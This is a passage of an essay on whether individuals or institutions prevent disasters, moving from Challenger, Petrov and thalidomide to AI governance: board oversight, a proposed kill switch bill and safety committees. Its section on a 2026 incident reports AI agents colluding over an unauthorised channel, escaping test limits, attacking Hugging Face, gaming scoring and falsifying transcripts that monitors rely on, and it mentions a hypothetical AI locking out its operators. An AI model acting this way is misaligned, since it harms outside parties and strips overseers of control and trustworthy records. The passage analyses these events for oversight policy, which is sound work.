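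The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on Challenger expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. She attributed the decision to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a danger sign as ordinary because nothing has yet gone wrong. The first eroded ring surprised the engineers. They studied it, found a reason to think the joint would hold, and flew again, then treated the safe return as evidence for accepting slightly more damage next time. Boisjoly's colleagues had signed many of these judgements, so on the last evening they were arguing against judgements they had made themselves. NASA had always demanded hard numbers, and by that standard their worry about cold was too vague to stop a launch. The pressure to keep flying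 had made every earlier compromise easier. NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about the discussion.

Boisjoly disagreed with much of this. In a 1989 article with Ellen Curtis and Eugene Mellican, he insisted that individual managers were responsible for their choices. Nobody forced a manager to make the remark about hats, but replacing the managers would probably not have changed how NASA judged damage. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft.

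Boisjoly's case is one of the strongest historical tests of whether one person's warning can prevent a disaster. He was an expert, had warned in writing six months earlier, and was on the call with people who could delay the launch. They expected him to prove that the shuttle would fail, rather than asking their own side to prove that it would not.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear plant. People there checked one another's work, practised constantly and reported their own mistakes. They followed a strict chain of command in quiet periods, but when trouble came, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. These findings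 partly answer Perrow, who thought an organisation could not be both centralised and free to improvise.

The psychologist Karl Weick liked to tell the story of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The crew sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere until the tool was found. The next day the captain held a ceremony to praise the sailor for speaking up. On such a ship, preventing accidents is part of everyone's job and seldom requires heroism.

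Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the Berkeley group's theory against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal as a case that should have favored the Berkeley theory, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, but the evidence did not support the theory. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm at other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

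In some of Sagan's cases, the safety measures themselves created a danger. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had gone off, commanders in the United States would have seen what they expected to see in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the military services often blamed individuals or hid the facts, and so learned less than they could have.

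He concluded that Perrow had the better theory. La Porte replied that his group had described a few unusual organisations and had never promised that others could copy them. No accidental nuclear war has happened, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance of getting from 1949 to 1993 without any.

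The crew of a well-run aircraft carrier lands planes thousands of times and learns from each landing. Staff at frontier AI companies have had little practice with their current models, because the companies change them every few months.

### Layers with holes

The British psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on duty. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as a bad design or a staff shortage, which managers may have created years before.

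If three layers each miss 20 per cent of dangerous events and fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get through all three. Many more get through when the layers share a flaw. In the table, each layer still misses 20 per cent overall, but some of those misses have a common cause that defeats every layer at once.

| Share of each layer's misses that has a common cause | Three layers let through | With a fourth layer that has the same flaw | With a fourth layer that is fully independent |
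|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 5.4% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Half | 10.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 4% |

When layers of protection share a flaw, adding another of the same kind is almost useless, while adding an independent one cuts failures by about four-fifths. For example, three Thiokol engineers with the same charts would have been little better than one. The layers have to differ, as in Kulveit's nuclear power plant. A lone rescuer is at best one more layer, and is most valuable when they use different information and answer to different people from everyone else.

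### Who does the rescuing

Most of the rescuers after a disaster are people who happen to be nearby. In 1963 three sociologists, Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University and began sending teams to interview survivors and officials soon after disasters. They found that people seldom panicked and mostly helped one another, and that new groups formed to do work no agency had planned for. The disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata estimated that neighbours and relatives freed about 27,000 of some 35,000 people trapped by the Kobe earthquake of 1995. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats took several hundred thousand people off Manhattan within hours, although nobody had planned it.

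Officials who expect panic can do harm. The sociologists Caron Chess and Lee Clarke called this "elite panic". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news reports spread rumours of murder and mass looting, most of them false or exaggerated. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and go after looters while people were still waiting on rooftops.

People do not always behave well in disasters. Quarantelli himself documented widespread looting on the island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Disasters that companies cause, such as oil spills, can also leave a community quarrelling for years over who is to blame. The findings apply to AI only for harms that leave people able to respond, and people can do little against an AI system that nobody can see. Still, fear of public panic is a poor reason for a company or government to keep an AI incident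 secret, because the people affected are often the first who could respond.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026. It discovered the attack on its systems, began replacing stolen credentials and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, writing as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data.

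OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, and the history it gives there has a clear incubation period:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
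| 5 July | After another alarm, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the tests |

The early July repairs look like one of Turner's decoy problems. Staff fixed the software flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site in May. OpenAI says it has no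 evidence connecting its agents' activity there that month to the July attack.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and they hoped Hugging Face would hold clues to how it worked. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined it, though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

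OpenAI had unintentionally helped to create these conditions. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In earlier training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a broken task by unintended means, and they did so more often as that training went on. These are latent conditions in Reason's sense, and the people on call in June could not have seen them in a single alert.

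Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* story by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Marcus (2026) reproduces the story's opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. House Democrats complained that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered their first letter, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

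*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a different account, which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave to MIT Technology Review. He described the hacks as accidents in the testing of experimental models, all from one cluster of activity in May and June that involved the same few models and flawed procedures. OpenAI has since dropped those procedures. Chen's explanation partly supports the two employees, who had reportedly warned about flawed testing. It does not show that they foresaw a break-in, and outsiders don't know how many other warnings the executives received that year. But the reported reply resembles the pressure to keep flying that Vaughan found at NASA, because executives who treat a release date as fixed can override a warning without thinking it is wrong.

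The METR and Redwood investigation could not settle who was at fault. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster had no such limits and could call NASA's managers to testify in public.

In October OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on a replay of the incident. Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but easy to overrate, because OpenAI designed the monitors after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI had one on 27 June, two weeks before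 the attack, and let the test continue. The September incident that led OpenAI to halt training was a better test of the monitors. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The new system has several layers, as Reason would recommend. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that security controls must overlap and be independent, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes "defense in depth" from the first research to public release. Making the layers independent will be the difficult part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, to test ways of fooling the automatic scoring. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. If one did, every monitor that relied on those logs could miss the same thing. Detectors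 based on a model's internal activity would not share that weakness, although they may have others.

### Do accidents create institutions?

OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident frightening enough to make governments and companies act but small enough to recover from. Many plans that look politically hopeless today implicitly depend on such an incident.

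The response to the Three Mile Island accident is the best precedent. Nine months after the accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect every nuclear plant in the country. INPO grades the plants and announces the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. Insurers charge plants with poor grades more. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s, though better equipment and stricter regulation also contributed.

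Joseph Rees called his history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because nuclear companies knew that one more accident could turn the public against all of them. But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

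The effect of other disasters wore off. NASA set up a new safety office after the loss of Challenger, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA's safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were meant to check. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers in Texas developed a vaccine. By 2016 they were ready to move towards human trials, but nobody would fund them. Three years later, a closely related virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

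Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that earthquakes in the United States led to more new policy than hurricanes did. Seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready, but no comparable group was promoting hurricane policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of about fifteen years over oil spill legislation. Congress passed a law within seventeen months, drawing largely on bills its members already knew.

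The AI industry has made a start. The Decoder reports that METR called for companies to log agent misbehaviour and open the most serious incidents to independent investigation. In November, four months after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under written rules for publication and for settling disputes. OpenAI moved faster than the nuclear industry did in 1979, but INPO covered every operator and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Electricity companies could also share safety information freely because they rarely competed for customers, whereas AI companies compete fiercely and four of them are defending a lawsuit over their talk of slowing down. The Australian government says it waited 84 days to hear from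 OpenAI about a breach of its health system.

A plan that waits for a warning shot works only if the warning comes before a catastrophe, people respond to it, and the response takes effect in time. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious but survivable incident is 20 per cent and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent. The warning then comes first about 91 per cent of the time. If it leads to effective rules half the time and those rules take three years to work, the plan succeeds about 43 per cent of the time, leaving aside any second warning. If a dangerous AI would hide its abilities until it could win, survivable incidents might be as rare as catastrophes, and the plan's chance of success would fall to about 24 per cent.

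People may also disagree about whether they have had their warning. Chen attributes the break-in to testing procedures that OpenAI has dropped. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought it proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (quoted by ABC News). His company's business is open AI, which gave him a commercial reason to hold this view. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. A run of incidents that kill nobody could build support for regulation, or people could come to see escaped agents as a normal part of testing, much as NASA's engineers came to accept eroded O-rings. Legislators can lower that risk by agreeing beforehand which incidents will trigger an outside investigation, and by having investigators and draft rules ready.

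## Giving one person or board the power to stop

An institution can decide in advance which person or body has recognised authority to stop a dangerous project. This arrangement combines features of both kinds of plan. Safety comes from a single decision, as with a lone decisive actor, but the institution defines the power and can replace whoever holds it. Roger Boisjoly lacked this authority when he argued against launching Challenger.

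The power is likely to work only under five conditions:

- The law or the organisation's rules clearly grant it.
- Its holder can get the facts without relying on the people who want to go ahead.
- The project waits if the holder is unsure or does nothing.
- Nobody can punish the holder for an unwelcome decision.
- The people running the project obey.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after submitting a complete application unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues thought Merrell's evidence of safety was poor, so she told the company its application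 was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and Kelsey asked for something else that was missing.

Kelsey did not yet know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients, and she later asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted the FDA about fifty times to press for approval, but her superiors supported her. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

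Unlike Boisjoly, Kelsey never had to prove the danger. The weak point was that Merrell could have put the drug on sale if she had missed the deadline even once.

Congress corrected this in October 1962. Since then, a company has had to show that a new drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it. Congress also tightened the rules on drug trials, over which Kelsey had little power. While she held up the application, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. About 20,000 Americans took them. At least 17 children in the United States were born with thalidomide injuries, some of them to mothers who got the drug abroad.

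Making everyone wait also does harm, but this is harder to see because the public rarely hears about reviewers who block good drugs or the patients who needed them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the reform, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes.

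### Two Soviet officers

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He told them it was false, though he was not certain. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

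Petrov could neither launch missiles nor forbid a launch. His report went to the headquarters of the warning forces, which answered to the general staff and the political leaders, who alone could order an attack. The Russian government said in 2006 that no leader would have ordered one on the evidence of a single system. It had an obvious motive for saying this, and Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a surprise attack and would have had only minutes to decide. Still, somebody else might well have caught the error. If others would have caught it 95% of the time, Petrov reduced the chance of war that night by five percentage points, which would still be an extraordinary achievement. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook.

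On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing, and only Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused.

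The evidence for this version is thin. Orlov recalled that Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, not that they outvoted him. Other submariners disputed parts of Orlov's account. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya compared the submariners' recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005) and found that they disagreed even about when their orders allowed them to use the torpedo. Arkhipov probably helped to calm the captain, but nobody can show that B-59 would have fired without him.

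Requiring three officers to agree would be valuable whatever Arkhipov did. In the earlier model of group decisions, one person wrongly approves a harmful act 16 per cent of the time, and three independent people would all do so only 0.4 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because officers in the same overheated submarine do not judge independently.

Famous rescues are also a biased sample. Suppose there are 20 false alarms, the officer on duty judges each one correctly half the time, and superiors catch nine in ten of the mistakes. The chance that at least one alarm leads to war is then 64 per cent. If none does, historians will find about ten officers who judged correctly and no disasters, and may conclude that people in this position can be relied on. A war might leave no historians to record the failure. Either way, the officers whose superiors corrected their mistakes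 will mostly be forgotten, although their cases show better than the heroes' how safe the system was.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to dismiss him. Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

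Testimony in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how little the directors had known about the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026) in The Verge. She was used to the board being poorly informed. The directors depended heavily on Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to RTÉ, he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman.

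Toner said that no single act had led to the dismissal. She cited a pattern that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

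The board lost because the people it needed would not go along with it:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many admired Altman, and many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which his dismissal put at risk. Murati and Sutskever, whose complaints had helped to bring about the dismissal, both signed the threat. Sutskever testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.
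- **Investors.** They could not vote the directors out, but they could withhold money and abandon the share sale, and they pressed for Altman's return.
- **Microsoft.** It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him, which made the staff's threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he received no details of why the board had acted and thought it "sort of amateur city", according to Lopatto (2026). Microsoft later suggested 14 people for the new board, only one of whom eventually joined it.

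The directors could not have stopped the work even by letting OpenAI collapse, because Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology and most of the staff were ready to continue the work at Microsoft. A board with complete legal authority over a company can therefore have almost no power over the research.

Explaining the decision might have helped the board. The directors gave staff no specific example of what Altman had done, so employees had to decide whether to trust an accusation they could not check against a leader they knew. But the dismissal is an imperfect test of authority to stop, because the board removed a person and did not try to halt a model. Employees might more readily accept a two-week delay for a stated safety reason than the loss of their chief executive and their share sale.

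### The kill switch bill

Kill switches for AI are popular in Congress, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 answers all three questions. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary must first determine that one of these incidents has occurred outside structured testing:

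- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Government inspectors would check that the company had carried out the order, and the secretary would have to report the reasons for it to Congress.

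The bill would clearly improve on the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it. The bill would supply some rules, though it would leave in place the export controls on which the June order was based. It also sets no expiry date for shutdown orders, whereas a judge's emergency order is limited to 14 days.

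The bill's biggest gap is the exception for testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that once the agents attacked a real company, the test was no longer in a "controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If officials applied that revenue threshold to each model separately, a model released in January could escape the law until the following January. The secretary could change these definitions by regulation.

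Information would also arrive slowly, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident. If that period had started with OpenAI's alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face.

The secretary could act only after an incident, so a model would keep running by default, whereas new drugs since 1962 have needed approval before they can be sold. The president can also dismiss the secretary at will. A president determined to win a race with China could fire a secretary who ordered a shutdown, and one with a grudge against a company could press the secretary to order one.

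A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The largest fine would take roughly a ninth of that, which a company competing for a much larger prize could pay. The bill also provides for court action, which is probably the stronger threat because executives who ignore a court order can be held in contempt.

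For a shutdown order to work, the AI system has to obey as well. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, begins with a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. An order from Washington would achieve nothing by then. The bill's requirement to maintain a working shutdown capability may therefore matter more than the power to order its use, especially if companies have to test that capability regularly.

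The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, holds special shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before its flotation") describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, describes a narrower power to choose directors, with no general vote otherwise. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to learn of the danger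 and persuade or replace directors, who would then have to instruct the chief executive.

A vacancy on the board made this harder. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, Dario, as chief executive, would normally have had the deciding vote. The Trust could have fixed this at any time by filling its fourth seat, which had been empty since May.

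Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. But the agreement that governs the Trust was not public when loops wrote, so outsiders could not tell what else the trustees were entitled to know. The trustees also have other work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists two chief executives of other organisations, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

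The trustees are fairly well protected from reprisal because they choose their own successors, but their independence from Anthropic is less secure. In August one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an executive at the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave would remove the doubt.

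Others can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust, as a check on the trustees, and called it a "modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Under the October filing, Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the general votes, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

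Some check of this kind is necessary, because trustees can also be wrong. But it gives formal power to the same sort of people who defeated OpenAI's board. If the Trust tried to stop a valuable model, the founders and employees would be among those with the most to lose. The arrangement is safest if the founders want restraint and investors oppose it. It gives the least protection if the founders have misjudged the danger.

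### Safety committees and evaluators

Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Soon after the agreement, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever held back a model.

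The power to stop a release suits a model that would be dangerous in customers' hands. It is less clearly useful against the dangers of 2026, since the July attack and the September incident both involved models that OpenAI was training or testing. Kelsey's authority had the same gap, because Merrell could hand out thalidomide in trials while she blocked its sale. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee heard the warnings two employees reportedly sent to executives months before the attack. A committee that learns of risks mainly through management may learn of them too late.

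One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

Outside evaluators have nearly the opposite strengths. Those working inside OpenAI can find and publish problems, but they cannot halt anything. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would task licensed outside bodies with assessing whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate, but somebody would still have to act on even a damning assessment.

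A company could give its evaluators a small power of their own, such as putting a training run on hold for seven days, or longer if the safety committee extends the hold. With a limit of four holds a year, an overcautious evaluator could delay training by at most 28 days, plus any extensions the committee chose. OpenAI's halt in September lasted six days, so a delay of this length is evidently bearable. The evaluators would also need contracts that management cannot end early, because otherwise management could dismiss them after the first unwelcome hold.
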